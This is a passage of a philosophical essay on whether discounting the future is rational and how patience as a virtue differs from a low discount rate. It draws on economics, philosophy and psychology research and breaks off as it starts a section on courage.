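Many early neoclassical economists agreed with Socrates. Jevons included a weight for delay in his formula, but thought that a being of perfect good sense would leave it out. Alfred Marshall's example of recklessness was someone who goes on a drinking bout instead of buying a new coat. Callender recounts that most economists of the period saw the preference for sooner pleasures as a character flaw and thought it especially common in the labouring classes. Arthur Pigou and Frank Ramsey later attributed it to a fault in thinking, which Pigou called a "faulty telescopic faculty" and Ramsey called a weakness of imagination.

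Most philosophers who have written on the subject think it is rational to care equally about all parts of one's life. Henry Sidgwick thought that this equal concern is a large part of what people mean by pursuing pleasure rationally rather than impulsively. John Rawls held that something's being earlier or later is not in itself a rational ground for caring about it more or less. He allowed that a nearer good may be more certain, and that people's capacity to enjoy things changes, but taking these into account is different from preferring a good because it is nearer. David Brink holds that the timing of a good matters only through what it contributes to the value of the whole life. Callender (2022) points out in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?* that someone who accepts this can still prefer a life that goes from rags to riches over one that goes the other way. That preference is about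 the shape of a life and does not change as the person ages.

The main argument for temporal neutrality is that it is arbitrary to care about nearness. Smartt (2021), in *Arbitrariness Arguments against Temporal Discounting*, defends Meghan Sullivan's principle that a prudent person's preferences are insensitive to arbitrary differences. Another objection is that people who favour the near choose a life that they themselves expect to be worse, as Greene stresses in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*. A woman whose δ is 0.9 a year, and who is certain to live another fifty years, would rather have a hundred days of pain 44 years from now than one day of the same pain today, because 0.9⁴⁴ is slightly less than a hundredth. When the hundred days began, she would find it hard to defend her choice except by saying that the pain used to be far away.

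Lowry and Peterson (2016), in *Pure Time Preference*, defend caring about time for its own sake. They argue that when two options are equally valuable, their values cancel out and do not give anyone a reason to be indifferent. So a person choosing between opera tickets for this month and next may simply prefer to go sooner. That seems right, but the argument only covers ties, so it does not justify Homer's choice of one doughnut today over nearly two tomorrow.

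### How exponential discounting became the standard

Paul Samuelson introduced the exponential formula in 1937 because it was easy to work with. He called several of its assumptions arbitrary and wrote that the idea of using it for ethical judgements of policy "deserves the impatience of modern economists". Ramsey, who had used the same formula in 1928, also refused to treat it as a standard of rationality.

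In the 1950s, Robert Strotz asked when a person who keeps re-evaluating a plan will carry it out, and proved that only discounting at a constant rate guarantees that they will. A person who discounts in any other way may reverse a preference merely because time has passed, and someone else could profit from the reversal.

Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, shows how with deliberately extreme numbers. Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday, both days are some way off, and she values a unit on Thursday at 0.8 of a unit on Wednesday. She therefore agrees to give up 20 units on Wednesday for 30 more on Thursday, which are worth 24 Wednesday units to her. She now expects 40 and 90. By Tuesday, Wednesday is close, so she values a Thursday unit at only 0.2 of a Wednesday one. She gives up 40 units on Thursday, now worth 8 Wednesday units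 to her, for 10 on Wednesday. Although she agreed to both trades, she ends up with 50 on each day, worse off on both than when she started.

Economists of Samuelson's time had stopped criticising individual preferences and judged only whether a person's preferences were consistent. Greene suggests that they still disliked favouring the near, as the older economists had, and that calling a preference inconsistent over time was the closest their method let them come to criticising it. This is speculative, but it would explain why they came to admire the exponential formula even though it permits any amount of impatience. Greene notes that an exponential discounter who never sets the alarm may be just as bad at getting up to exercise as a hyperbolic discounter who sets it and then ignores it.

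### Three conditions that are easy to confuse

Suppose a researcher asks someone the following questions.

- A: On 1 January, would you like $100 today or $110 on 8 January?
- B: Also on 1 January, would you like $100 on 1 March or $110 on 8 March?
- C: On 1 March, would you like $100 today or $110 on 8 March?

A person satisfies *Stationarity* if they answer A and B alike, so that a week's wait counts the same whether it is near or far. They satisfy *Consistency* if they answer B and C alike, making the same choice between two payments when they are close as when they were distant. They satisfy *Invariance* if they answer A and C alike, treating the same choice the same way whatever the date. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, showed that any two of these properties imply the third. For example, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Nobody can therefore violate just one of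 them.

| Person | A | B | C | Conditions satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential discounter with a low rate | $110 | $110 | $110 | All three |
| Hyperbolic discounter who never changes | $100 | $110 | $100 | Invariance only |
| Someone who becomes more patient | $100 | $110 | $110 | Consistency only |
| Someone with an unexpected bill in February | $110 | $110 | $100 | Stationarity only |

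Most experiments on discounting ask questions like A and B on a single day. Researchers have often taken different answers to the two questions as a sign of irrational reversals, but the second and third people in the table give the same answers as each other, and only the second later changes his mind. Callender argues that without the link to reversals, Stationarity has little appeal. It also implies that someone who prefers fish, vegetables, fish to vegetables, fish, vegetables on three successive evenings should keep that preference when a fish dinner is added the evening before both menus. Someone who dislikes having fish two nights running could violate this without any apparent irrationality.

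Few researchers have gone back to ask question C. Janssens, Kramer and Swart, in *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting*, did so in 2012 with members of farming households in Kwara State, Nigeria. Interviewers asked them to divide ten vouchers between an earlier date and one a month later. A voucher was worth 200 naira on the later date and between 100 and 200 on the earlier one, and the largest possible payment was about three days' wages. At the first interview, people made one division between dates two and three months away, and another between the next day and a month later. Two months later the interviewers came back unannounced and let 240 of them revise the first division, whose earlier date was now the next day.

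Of these people, 43.4% violated Consistency by changing the division. Only 24.2% violated both Consistency and Stationarity, as a hyperbolic discounter would, and in nearly half of those cases the two changes went in opposite directions. Callender reports that more people violated Invariance than either of the other conditions. Those who violated Consistency but not Stationarity had less access to informal credit than the other participants and had lost more wealth in the meantime. Many of them resemble the person with the unexpected bill. A farmer who runs short of cash before the harvest and takes her vouchers sooner has changed her mind for a good reason.

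*Four days later in Cincinnati* (2012) also followed people over time. If people discount hyperbolically, those who change their minds should mostly switch from the later reward to the sooner one as the sooner one approaches. Instead, switches in the two directions were equally common. This counts against Ainslie's explanation of temptation, at least as an account of what most people do in experiments. It is weaker evidence about Sam, because the Nigerian participants could never have their money sooner than the next day, and a voucher is less tempting than an open bottle.

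### Does a rational person stick to a plan?

Callender constructs the best argument he can for exponential discounting before rejecting it. In this argument, the threat of exploitation supports Consistency, and the arbitrariness of dates supports Invariance. Together they imply Stationarity, which, with the usual assumptions about preferences, implies exponential discounting.

He doubts that being exploitable in principle makes anyone irrational. Only someone who knew that Alice would change her mind, and at what prices, could carry out the trades, and most people never meet such a person. But they may come closer to doing so than he allows. Ahmed mentions people who buy annual gym memberships and hardly use them, although they may just be overconfident about how often they will go.

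Callender also objects that people change. If somebody bought a bright orange car because he preferred one ten years ago, we would think him odd rather than admirably consistent. Callender's own favourite ice cream used to be coffee and is now chocolate. One could reply that his ultimate preference, for whichever flavour he most enjoys at the time, has never changed, and that only ultimate preferences need to be consistent. But then any apparent inconsistency could reflect a constant ultimate preference, and no experiment could detect a violation of the consistency requirement.

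Derek Parfit thought that changes in people could justify discounting the future. In *Personal Identity and Rationality* (1982), he asked what follows if being the same person over time is a matter of many separate connections. Joseph Butler had thought that on John Locke's view, an ancestor of this one, concern for one's own future would rest on a fallacy. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit drew a more moderate conclusion. Memories, intentions and character traits connect a person with a later self, and there are usually fewer of these connections over longer periods. If they are one reason to care about one's own future, it can be rational to care less about the distant future.

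Ahmed replies that this would make people exploitable. Suppose half of Alice's connections are memories and half are traits, and each day she loses 50% of the remaining memories and 20% of the remaining traits. She keeps 65% of her connections after one day, 44.5% after two and about 32% after three. Delaying a good from tomorrow to the day after therefore multiplies its value by 0.68, but delaying it one more day multiplies it by 0.72. The rate of loss slows because the short-lived connections go first. Alice therefore ends up discounting in roughly the way that allowed others to profit from her on Tuesday. She could avoid this by becoming more patient as she ages, but Ahmed sees no reason why the length of her past should determine how much she cares about her future.

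Whether that refutes Parfit depends on how bad it is to be exploitable. Brian Hedden defends time-slice rationality, on which what a person ought to do now depends only on their present state of mind, and their past and future selves have no more authority than other people. On this view, Monday's Alice and Tuesday's Alice are like two neighbours who each make a sensible bargain but together end up with less, and neither has been irrational. Yesterday's resolution would then count for about as much as a neighbour's advice, which anyone who admires people for keeping resolutions will find hard to accept. Dale Dorsey has also argued against the neutralist majority.

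Even if Parfit is right, his argument justifies only a modest discount over short periods. Sam values tomorrow's clear head at half of what it will be worth when he has it, but a person's connection to his future self does not weaken by half overnight. Over forty years the argument has more force, and it might excuse some young people for saving little. But Parfit added that great imprudence may be morally wrong, because we ought not to do to our future selves what it would be wrong to do to others. A young smoker's fault would then be something like a lack of consideration, a virtue von Wright distinguished from temperance.

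### Can anyone separate time from everything else?

According to the arbitrariness objection, it is irrational to care about time itself, but not about things that come with time, such as uncertainty or ageing. Callender doubts that anyone can separate the two in practice. When he was young, he never filled the tank of his unreliable car because he did not expect the car to last long enough to use the fuel. People near the end of their lives have similar reasons to hesitate before buying a new roof. Ageing is tied to physical processes that give time its direction, so a person who cared about time but ignored everything that goes with it would be so unlike us that their preferences could hardly guide ours. Callender compares time with distance. People prefer to live far from rubbish dumps and near hiking trails, but nobody asks how much they discount for distance itself.

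Greene's reply is convincing. A neutralist can object to nearness as a reason without finding anybody who prefers a cookie today only because it is sooner. Suppose a man chooses a fish and chip shop partly because it is cheap and partly because it offers a higher chance of food poisoning. The second reason is bad even if nobody ever chooses a meal for that reason alone. Likewise, if nearness is a bad reason, it remains bad when mixed with good ones.

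Smartt answers the related worry that researchers cannot tell which reasons a person has. It may be hard to find out whether a woman takes the sooner doughnut because she dislikes waiting or because she simply favours what is nearer in time, but there is a fact of the matter, and redescribing her preference does not change it. Callender's point is a bigger problem for experimenters, who would have to control for everything other than time before calling anyone irrational. Studying attitudes to past events does not avoid this difficulty, even if those attitudes seem purer because nobody can do anything about the past. Miller, Norton and Latham argue in *Pure and Impure Time Preferences* that such attitudes differ more from person to person than philosophers had supposed.

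In *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting* (2023), Callender derives exponential discounting from two neutral attitudes. Someone who thinks it irrelevant when "now" is will satisfy Consistency, and someone who thinks calendar dates irrelevant will satisfy Invariance. Greene had already objected to this kind of argument. A libertarian who thinks all taxation is theft does not favor a flat tax over a progressive one. Likewise, Sidgwick and Rawls opposed all discounting, so they did not favor exponential discounting in general, only the case where the rate is zero. Callender concedes in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?* that someone who is also neutral about how far away a good is will not discount at all. Sidgwick and Rawls are most naturally read as neutral in that stronger sense.

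The exponential formula looks even odder when applied to the past. If an event's weight falls by a tenth for each year into the future, it rises by a ninth for each year into the past, so a visit to the dentist ten years ago should matter nearly three times as much as one today. Economists avoid this by leaving out the past, since no decision can change it.

### The consistent glutton

Exponential discounting is a poor guide to good character. A man whose δ is 0.99 *a day* seems patient, since he will wait until tomorrow for anything about 1% better. But over ten years the weight he gives an outcome falls to 0.99³⁶⁵⁰, or about one part in 10¹⁶. He will go to a banquet tonight even if it would bring on an illness ten years from now a million times as bad as the banquet is good. He planned to go last week, he would make the same decision tomorrow, and no trader can exploit him. Callender says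 the exponential discounter's only sure virtue, if it is one, is keeping to his plans, which may be full of gluttony and greed.

This man is very like Aristotle's intemperate man, who stands by his choices. He may still have regrets, since Callender points out that people care much less about pleasures once they are over. Someone who spends a fortune in a wild weekend can regret it on Monday, even though he discounted exponentially throughout. But if rationality requires only consistency, nobody can tell him on Friday that he is making a mistake. So anyone who defends temperance as rational weighing needs some limit on the discount rate itself.

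Sacrificing too much for the future is also a fault. Callender mentions South Korea's long working week, which some people attribute to a norm against giving up later goods for present ones. Giving the present and the future equal weight does not mean always waiting, as shown by the two pieces of cake Callender uses to explain Jevons's formula. Suppose the first piece eaten on any day is worth 10 and a second on the same day is worth 6. Eating one piece today and one tomorrow is then worth 20, while saving both for tomorrow is worth 16.

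| Plan | Cake certain to keep | Even chance that it is gone tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Eat both today | 16 | 16 |
| Eat one each day | 20 | 15 |
| Save both for tomorrow | 16 | 8 |

A neutral person eats one of the two pieces each day if the cake will keep, and both today if it may not. Saving both pieces is never the best plan. Someone who always saves does no better than someone who always eats, and often does worse.

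### When waiting pays

*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) separates discounting from the growth of the reward. Under its rule, a person should wait while the reward's proportional growth rate is higher than their discount rate, and take the reward when the two rates become equal.

Suppose a tree adds the same amount of timber every year. At five years old it grows by about 20% a year, at ten by 10%, and at twenty by 5%. An owner with a discount rate of 5% a year should fell it after twenty years, and one with a rate of 10% after ten. A neutral owner should also fell it after twenty years if there is a 5% risk each year that fire will destroy it. Somebody who only sees the tree come down cannot tell whether the owner was impatient or worried about fire. Slower growth would have the same effect, which is one reason we can learn so little about a person from measured discount rates.

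The rule also limits how long it makes sense to wait. The teenager with the model aeroplane gains a great deal by letting the glue dry for an hour, but nothing more by leaving it for a week. If a reward always grew faster than a person discounted it, the person would wait for ever. That is a problem for neutrality if people are immortal, because waiting another day could always make a splurge a little bigger. Greene would allow a very slight preference for the near future, but only in that case.

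Risk can also produce the hyperbolic pattern. Suppose a stranger owes you money. There is an even chance that he is reliable and will certainly pay. Otherwise, there is a 50% chance each week that he will disappear. The chance that he is still there is 75% after one week, 62.5% after two and 56.25% after three. The value of the debt therefore falls by 25% over the first week, 17% over the second and 10% over the third. Tannira and Bettencourt show that averaging over a certain spread of possible risks gives exactly the formula A/(1 + kD).

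A person who discounts for this reason need not reverse any preference. If the stranger is still there after two weeks, he is 80% likely to be reliable and 90% likely to stay another week, as one would have calculated at the start. Someone who discounts this way becomes more patient as the debt survives, like the third person in the table of answers, and violates Stationarity and Invariance while satisfying Consistency.

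Poverty can also make a neutral person look impatient. Tannira and Bettencourt consider people who need some minimum to live on. In the simplest version of their formula, someone who consumes ten times the minimum needs savings to return about 2.2 percentage points more than the discount rate before planning for 2% growth in consumption. Someone who consumes only a tenth more than the minimum needs 22 points. An economist using standard methods would infer a very high discount rate for the second person, though the two might care equally about their futures. Irving Fisher conceded in 1930 that poverty makes impatience partly rational.

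This argument can justify too much. Tannira and Bettencourt note that mortality risk alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times lower than researchers observe. Other risks may account for the difference, but a model in which a rational person would behave as people do is not evidence that people behave that way for rational reasons. Sam is almost certain to wake up tomorrow, and no risk he faces would halve the value of waking with a clear head.

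### Blurred pictures of the future

The economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson suggest that people may care about the future as much as the present and still act as if they discounted it, because they can't imagine it precisely. Suppose a man judges that a holiday he is imagining would be worth 100 to him, while holidays he has imagined in the past have been worth 50 on average. He can trust his estimate if the holiday is tomorrow, but if it is two years away, he knows the estimate is rough and should move it towards the average, perhaps to 75. He does the same with distant troubles, which therefore seem less bad. When the average is zero and the imprecision grows steadily with delay, his estimate follows the hyperbolic formula exactly.

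This is close to what Socrates thought, except that the man makes no mistake, because he makes the best use of poor information. If Gabaix and Laibson are right, people should become more patient when they know more about a subject or think about it longer, and their patience should vary a great deal from one kind of choice to another. Their account and Ainslie's also predict different behaviour. A man who knows that his distant forecasts are rough has no reason to restrict his later choices, because he will know more when the time comes. If Sam asks his neighbour to look after the bottle, he expects his judgement or motivation to be worse on Monday evening, and imprecise forecasts do not explain that.

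### Is there a rate to aim at?

Greene thinks the dispute depends on whether anyone may criticise a preference for its content, and not only for its inconsistency with other preferences. If not, he accepts Callender's conclusion that people may discount the future as they please. There would then be no correct way of weighing the future for virtue to aim at. A consistent glutton would weigh the future as rationally as a temperate man, and some other argument would have to show what is wrong with him.

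If we may criticise what people care about, the best candidate for a rational pure discount rate is zero. Hardly anyone who has just lost a decade to illness thinks it was reasonable to risk those years because they were once ten years away. Parfit's argument may justify a rate slightly above zero over a lifetime, but the difference is too small to matter for choices between tonight and tomorrow, or this year and next.

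But a pure rate of zero does not tell anyone how much to save or how long to wait. Smartt's development of Sullivan's principle is more useful. He says a person can go wrong by giving a relevant consideration too much weight, as when someone takes a doughnut today because he overestimates how unpleasant a week's wait will be. By that standard, a temperate person must judge correctly how likely a later good is, how much it will grow, and how bad the wait will be. The right answers differ from one life to another, so a farmer in Kwara State who moves her vouchers to an earlier date in the months before the harvest may be weighing the future just as well as a salaried economist who leaves his unchanged.

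## Is patience more than a low discount rate?

A person can give the future the right weight and still be impatient, because patience also depends on how someone bears a wait. Economists would call a farmer patient for leaving her vouchers until the later date, even if she snapped at her children throughout the month-long wait.

A discount rate describes choices between sooner and later rewards, but people often need patience when they have no such choice. Sweeny (2024), in *On (Im)Patience*, notes that psychologists who study patience have mostly asked people to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. That leaves out people who can only wait, such as a driver in a traffic jam with no exit in sight or someone expecting a biopsy result. *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*, a commentary on a later repetition of Mischel's experiment, makes the same point about doctors' waiting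 rooms, where waiting earns no extra reward. Some psychologists therefore study the feeling separately from the choice. *Impatience Over Time* uses waiting for election results as an example and defines patience as "the experience of waiting without suffering".

### Staying calm when things go slowly

In *Patience*, Miller and Furr treat the virtue as a disposition with six components. The table applies them to a woman in a slow supermarket queue.

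| Component | What it means for her |
|---|---|
| Emotion | She tends to feel calm, and not angry, frustrated or overexcited |
| Motive | If she has to make an effort to stay calm, she does so mainly for good reasons |
| Judgement | She avoids thoughts that would set her off, and can tell how long a wait is reasonable |
| Behaviour | She doesn't sigh, shout or push |
| Consistency | She is the same in a traffic jam |
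| Stability | She is the same next month |

In their view, a situation calls for patience when someone makes slower progress towards a goal than she would like. She must care at least a little about the goal and believe that she can reach it. So a nurse who expects an old man to take ten minutes to walk to the bathroom, and has no wish for him to hurry, isn't exercising patience. A discount formula includes the delay but not this gap between the actual and the desired speed.

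Miller and Furr hold that a patient person meets slow progress with a *reasonable* level of calm. Calm here means only that the delay does not agitate her, so she can sing loudly in a traffic jam and still be patient. She has to stay calm only for a reasonable time, so she can hang up after thirty minutes on hold with the cable company, or write to a journal that has sat on a paper for six months, without being impatient. She can also be too calm, because slow progress towards ending a brutal war may call for anger.

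They still count her as patient if she has a flash of annoyance, as long as it is brief and she reliably calms down. Few people would otherwise qualify. Someone who has to fight down frustration for the whole forty minutes is only continent. A patient person's calm must also come partly from her own efforts, so calmness caused by a drug, hypnosis or brain damage does not count. Economists have no reason to care where a discount factor came from, so they would count someone as perfectly patient even if a pill had raised her δ to 1.

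Miller and Furr's condition on motives applies when a person has to make an effort to calm down. They accept it if a man in the queue does so because the cashier is a friend, because she is doing her best, or because it would be wrong to get upset with her. They don't accept a wish to impress the other customers or to earn a reward in the afterlife, even if he tries to earn it by doing what is right. A selfish motive may contribute, but his effort must come mainly from the good ones.

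This rules out the reason a discounting model would most naturally supply, that the person will be better off later. If John, the boy with the model aeroplane, calms himself because he wants straight wings, he fails the condition. That seems too strict. Miller and Furr consider making an exception for people who are patient with themselves while pursuing their own flourishing, and extending it to John would do no harm.

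### Anger, suffering and acceptance

Joseph Kupfer, who first told the story of John, defines patience as a disposition to accept delays in satisfying our desires when the circumstances or the desires themselves warrant it. A patient person must be able to tell which delays are worth accepting, and this depends partly on how much weight later goods deserve. Kupfer's definition is therefore more compatible with the economist's view of patience than other recent philosophical accounts are.

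He also describes impatience as "anger in the modality of time". Miller and Furr object that many impatient people are not angry. John isn't angry at the glue. He is just eager to get on with the tail. Denise Vigani imagines someone at an awards ceremony who is waiting to hear their own name while yet another speaker walks up to the podium. This person can hardly stand the wait, mostly because they are excited.

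Eamonn Callan thinks that patience controls despair as well as anger. He opens *Patience and Courage* (1993) by asking whether readers would rather be very cowardly or very impatient, and he expects almost everyone to choose impatience. A coward's compassion is useless whenever it conflicts with fear, while just people who cannot patiently endure tyranny may be the greatest threat to a tyrant. But Callan thinks that people who see patience as close to weakness are confused.

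In *Patience and Practical Wisdom*, Pianalto starts from an older and broader idea of patience. He finds that in the Oxford English Dictionary and in Christian, Buddhist and Islamic writers, patience includes enduring pain, tolerating other people's faults and persevering at a task, as well as waiting calmly. He thinks a patient person keeps her self-possession in all these situations and does not give way to anger or despair. This self-possession is a good she enjoys while she is being patient. If Pianalto is right, some of the value of patience belongs in the present term of the discounted sum, u₀, and would be there even if nothing good came later.

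Vigani's account is closer to Miller and Furr's because it also involves time and goals, but it does not require progress to be slower than the person wants. She thinks patience is worth choosing for its own sake, as a good way of relating to what is temporary.

### Patience with nothing to wait for

Nicolas Bommarito thinks that patience requires some suffering or frustration but need not involve waiting at all. He gives two examples.

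- A woman puts up with the snide remarks and backhanded compliments of an ill-tempered colleague. She isn't waiting for anything, and her patience lies in how she handles each remark when it comes.
- A parent is patient with a child who has special needs, although the parent is quite certain that the child's abilities and behaviour will never improve. The parent expects nothing to change, and is patient because of not getting angry.

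If Bommarito is right, patience cannot simply be a way of weighing the present against the future, because neither description mentions a future good.

Miller and Furr reply that each of these people must have some goal, since otherwise it is hard to see how they could be showing patience. The woman may want to end the conversation quickly, keep the peace in her department or become more forgiving. The parent may want to get the child through this outburst, or to be a better parent. Reaching any of these goals takes time, and putting up with not being there yet is a kind of waiting. Miller and Furr add that a number of people have told them they don't see the parent as a case of patience.

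Their reply is convincing about the outburst, because a parent in the middle of one does want it to end. It is less convincing about another goal on their list, treating the child with kindness and love. The parent is already succeeding at that while the child screams, so progress isn't slow. They also risk making their condition too easy to satisfy. They insist that patience is narrower than staying calm when irritated, and that pupils who annoy a teacher without holding up any of her goals do not test her patience. But if wanting an unpleasant thing to stop counts as a goal, every irritation holds up a goal, and patience is no longer narrower.

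Sweeny suggests a better way to draw the line. A manager whose employee misses a deadline may feel angry or disappointed, but she feels impatient only if it keeps happening and she starts to wonder why he hasn't improved yet. By this test, the colleague's tenth snide remark can try the woman's patience in a way that the first could not. But the parent who has stopped expecting improvement does not wonder this, and most people would still call the parent patient. So the parent remains a good counterexample to any account that ties patience to slow progress.

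A discounting theorist could say that the woman with the colleague does face a choice over time. A sharp answer would be a relief now but would make the office less peaceful for her later, so a high δ could explain why she keeps quiet. It could equally explain the silence of someone waiting for a good moment to take revenge. Pianalto quotes Gregory the Great, a sixth-century pope, as saying that someone who suffers a neighbour's wrongs in silence while looking for a suitable time for revenge "is not practicing patience but only displaying it".

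### Same weights, different tempers

John's three evenings were worth 3, 1 and 1 to him if he pressed on with the tail, and 0, 3 and 5 if he waited. Suppose his δ is 0.7. Pressing on is then worth 3 + 0.7 + 0.49 = 4.19, and waiting is worth 0 + 2.1 + 2.45 = 4.55, so he waits. Now suppose he can't settle while the glue dries. He picks at the wings and quarrels with his sister, so the first evening is worth −1 instead of 0. Waiting is now worth only 3.55, so he starts on the tail. He gives the finished aeroplane the same weight as before, but he finds the wait harder to bear.

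The calm John waits if his δ is above about 0.65, and the fretful one only if it is above about 0.78. Calm makes waiting less unpleasant without changing how much the future counts. If the fretful John's δ is between these two values, he doesn't wait, and an economist who assumed that an evening without glue was worth 0 to everybody would wrongly conclude that his δ was below 0.65. Some of the steep discounting that experimenters find may come from the unpleasantness of waiting.

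Suppose two versions of John both have a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, and both wait, but one finds the evening of waiting unpleasant. They weigh the future identically and make the same choice, but only the other John is patient, so patience is not the same thing as a low discount rate. The definition could also include how unpleasant John finds waiting, but then patience would no longer depend on δ alone.

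The opposite case is a person who calmly chooses the smaller good now. A woman of sixty might turn down a generous pension for a much less valuable lump sum and spend it on a new kitchen, though she has no special need of the money. Her δ is far too low by any reasonable standard. The builders then take eight months, during which she cooks on a camping stove, brings them tea and never raises her voice. Her family may well think she is foolish about money, but they could hardly call her impatient. Her δ may help to predict how much she saves or how well she cooperates with strangers, but not how she treats the builders during the delay.

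Kupfer could answer that she turned down a worthwhile delay, so she lacks part of the virtue. But people would more naturally call her improvident, which suggests that bearing delays well and choosing them wisely are different traits.

### Bearing sorrow and aiming far off

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, in *The Summa Theologica* (1947 translation), distinguished patience from courage. He thought that moral virtues protect reason against the passions, and that patience protects it against sorrow, which can make people abandon what is good. Courage chiefly concerns fear of future dangers, while patience lets a person endure present harms without excessive sorrow. Aquinas treated patience as a lesser virtue attached to courage, because the danger of death is harder to bear than other hardships.

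Longanimity, called longsuffering in English Bibles, is the virtue of aiming at something a long way off. Aquinas thinks it is closer to magnanimity, the virtue of aiming at great things, than to patience, because it concerns hope for a good rather than sorrow over an evil.

He allows that they overlap. Hardship is more difficult to endure when the good that makes it worthwhile is a long time coming, and the delay itself makes people sad. He quotes Proverbs: "Hope that is deferred afflicteth the soul." Someone who waits years for a visa to join her husband will probably need both virtues.

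Discounting fits longanimity much better than it fits patience. A person who gives distant goods their full weight has most of what she needs to keep pursuing them, although she must also believe she can get them. In John's calculation, patience raises the value of the dull evening without changing δ. Aquinas describes this trait when he says that patience removes at the root the passions that hardships evoke.

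The division is not quite clean, however. Aquinas also says that nobody would choose sorrow for its own sake, so a patient person must bear it for a good he loves more than what he has lost. He adds that, in their fallen state, people endure evils more readily for present goods than for the future goods that true patience is concerned with. This is close to the claim that people give near goods too much weight. So even for Aquinas, a proper regard for later goods gives people a reason to be patient, as the justifying claim holds. But the goods he has in mind are those of grace, and he thinks no one can have true patience without God's help.

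### Patient thieves and people who wait too long

A burglar who watches a house for three months before breaking in has a high δ, at least for burglary. Economists call people patient whatever they are waiting for. Kupfer takes the same view of the virtue, and says that bank robbers and kidnappers may need patience as much as builders of model aeroplanes do. Aquinas disagrees. He answers the objection that covetous men bear many evils patiently to amass money by quoting Augustine, who says that those who bear evils in order to inflict them have "no patience at all", and that what we marvel at is their hardness of heart. This reply fits the burglar better than the miser, who may harm nobody but himself.

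Miller and Furr leave open whether patience requires good goals. They describe two equally skilled snipers on opposite sides of a war who are equally calm, for equally decent reasons. Only one side is just, but it seems odd to say that only one of the snipers is patient. They also imagine a man buying ingredients for a bomb to further a cause he wrongly believes to be just. He gets annoyed in the queue but calms down because it would be unfair to take it out on the cashier. His motive for staying calm is good even though his goal is terrible. Miller and Furr suggest that anyone who thinks a virtue must be good in itself can add a condition that the goals be good. Pianalto would add it, though he accepts that people often use the word "patient" without it.

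It is harder to say what is wrong with people who seem too patient. Ambrose Bierce called patience "a minor form of despair, disguised as a virtue". Economists can describe one sort of excess, in which someone puts off a pleasure for so long that she never enjoys it. But a man who feels no irritation after an hour on hold may have nothing better to do, and no mistaken view of the future. Miller and Furr would still fault him for staying calm too long. They also fault people who are too calm, such as someone untroubled by a grave injustice. They call neither fault an excess of patience, because they define patience as reasonable. Pianalto likewise blames such failures on other traits, like fear or a lack of confidence.

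Martin Luther King wrote from jail in Birmingham of "our legitimate and unavoidable impatience". Pianalto doubts that this was impatience, because it isn't impatient to act when the time has come. He thinks King's followers needed great patience to break the law openly and willingly accept the penalty. Economists would also have to call them patient, because they went to jail for rights that might take years to win. But King's followers could not have worked out from any value of δ that they had already waited long enough for other people to act.

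In *Can impatience be virtuous?*, Benziman (2022) describes Brian, who cannot wait for his partner Linda to come home from a business trip. Benziman thinks that Brian is impatient and that his impatience is appropriate, so patience is not always the right attitude. Miller and Furr could answer that a reasonable level of calm is fairly low in Brian's situation. But they would then have to call him patient even if he were pacing the arrivals hall.

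### What psychologists measure

The psychologist Sarah Schnitker measures patience as a trait. People who fill in her questionnaire rate from 1 to 5 how well various statements describe them over the past month. The statements are about such things as whether their friends would call them patient and whether they can help a slow learner without getting annoyed. Schnitker distinguishes patience with other people, in life's hardships and with daily hassles. The questionnaire includes no choices between money now and money later.

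Schnitker has also tried to teach patience. *The Future of Evidence-Based Temperance Interventions* describes a programme in which groups of three to six undergraduates met for four half-hour sessions over two weeks. They became more patient and less depressed than a control group, although these results rely on self-reports. In the University of Notre Dame's *Patience and Purpose in the Pursuit of Personal Projects*, Schnitker argues against the common idea that patient people are passive. She cites a 2017 study in which students listed ten personal projects, and concludes that patience helps people pursue their goals. Her evidence gives some support to the justifying claim, because it suggests that calm people get more of what they want.

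In Scientific American's *Patience Is a Process, Not a Virtue*, Sweeny describes patience as something we do rather than something we have. She regards impatience as an unpleasant emotion that arises when a delay seems unreasonable or unfair, and patience as a way of managing that emotion. A driver in a traffic jam might put on a podcast, decide to see the delay as a chance to catch up on the news, or take a deep breath and not honk. On this view, a child who waits for two marshmallows is being patient in one special situation, where she can end the delay by taking the one in front of her.

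Sweeny, Hawes and Karaman (2024), in *When Time Is the Enemy*, tested the theory in three studies with 1,401 participants, who were either Californian undergraduates or volunteers recruited online from more than twenty countries. Participants read short descriptions of everyday situations and rated from 1 to 7 how impatient they would feel. The researchers wrote different versions of each situation and randomly assigned each participant one. For example, a child makes noise in a cinema while the parents either do nothing or try everything they can to quiet the child.

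People expected to feel more impatient when someone was to blame, when they were on the way to see a favourite band rather than an unknown one, and when a government office was boring and uncomfortable. The length of the delay made no difference. People who imagined waiting two weeks for a biopsy result reported no more impatience than people who imagined waiting two days. How long they had originally expected to wait did matter. When people imagined a thirty-minute wait at the dentist's, those who had expected a few minutes were more impatient than those who had expected half an hour, but those who had expected an hour were no less impatient than the half-hour group.

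If these results hold up, they count against explaining impatience by discounting, because a discount formula depends mainly on delay. But the evidence is weak. Participants were guessing how they would feel, and each saw only one version, so someone who read about a two-week wait had no shorter wait to compare it with. In some scenarios, the longer wait also didn't seem longer to participants.

The researchers also asked what people would do about their impatience. Those who were more agreeable and empathetic, and less impulsive, said they would respond more patiently. But in all three studies people also said they would be less patient when someone was to blame. These results only partly support Sweeny's prediction that patience would depend mostly on the person and hardly at all on the situation.

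Sweeny and Aristotle's followers disagree most sharply about the best sort of person. If patience is a way of managing impatience, a woman so even-tempered that traffic jams no longer bother her has no occasion to be patient. To Aristotle's followers, Sweeny has described continence, and this woman has the virtue. Josh Dolin and Jason Baehr consider such people in *Intellectual Patience* (2025), their chapter in Nathan King's collection *The virtues of endurance* (2025). They think that patience controls urges that have to do with time, such as the urge to hurry. If patient people no longer feel these urges, they argue, patience is the reason. The same collection treats perseverance, or persistence in a difficult good, as a separate virtue from patience. Someone who finishes a ten-year research project in a constant rage at how long it is taking has persevered, presumably with a high δ, without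 ever being patient.

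## Does courage trade present fear for a later good?

Courage often does trade present fear for a later good. A woman with a lump in her neck makes this trade when she rings the clinic, accepting one frightening afternoon for the chance of early treatment. But the description fits only people who expect to be alive when the good arrives. A soldier who holds his position may lose the rest of his life, and the more weight he gives to the future, the more that loss counts.

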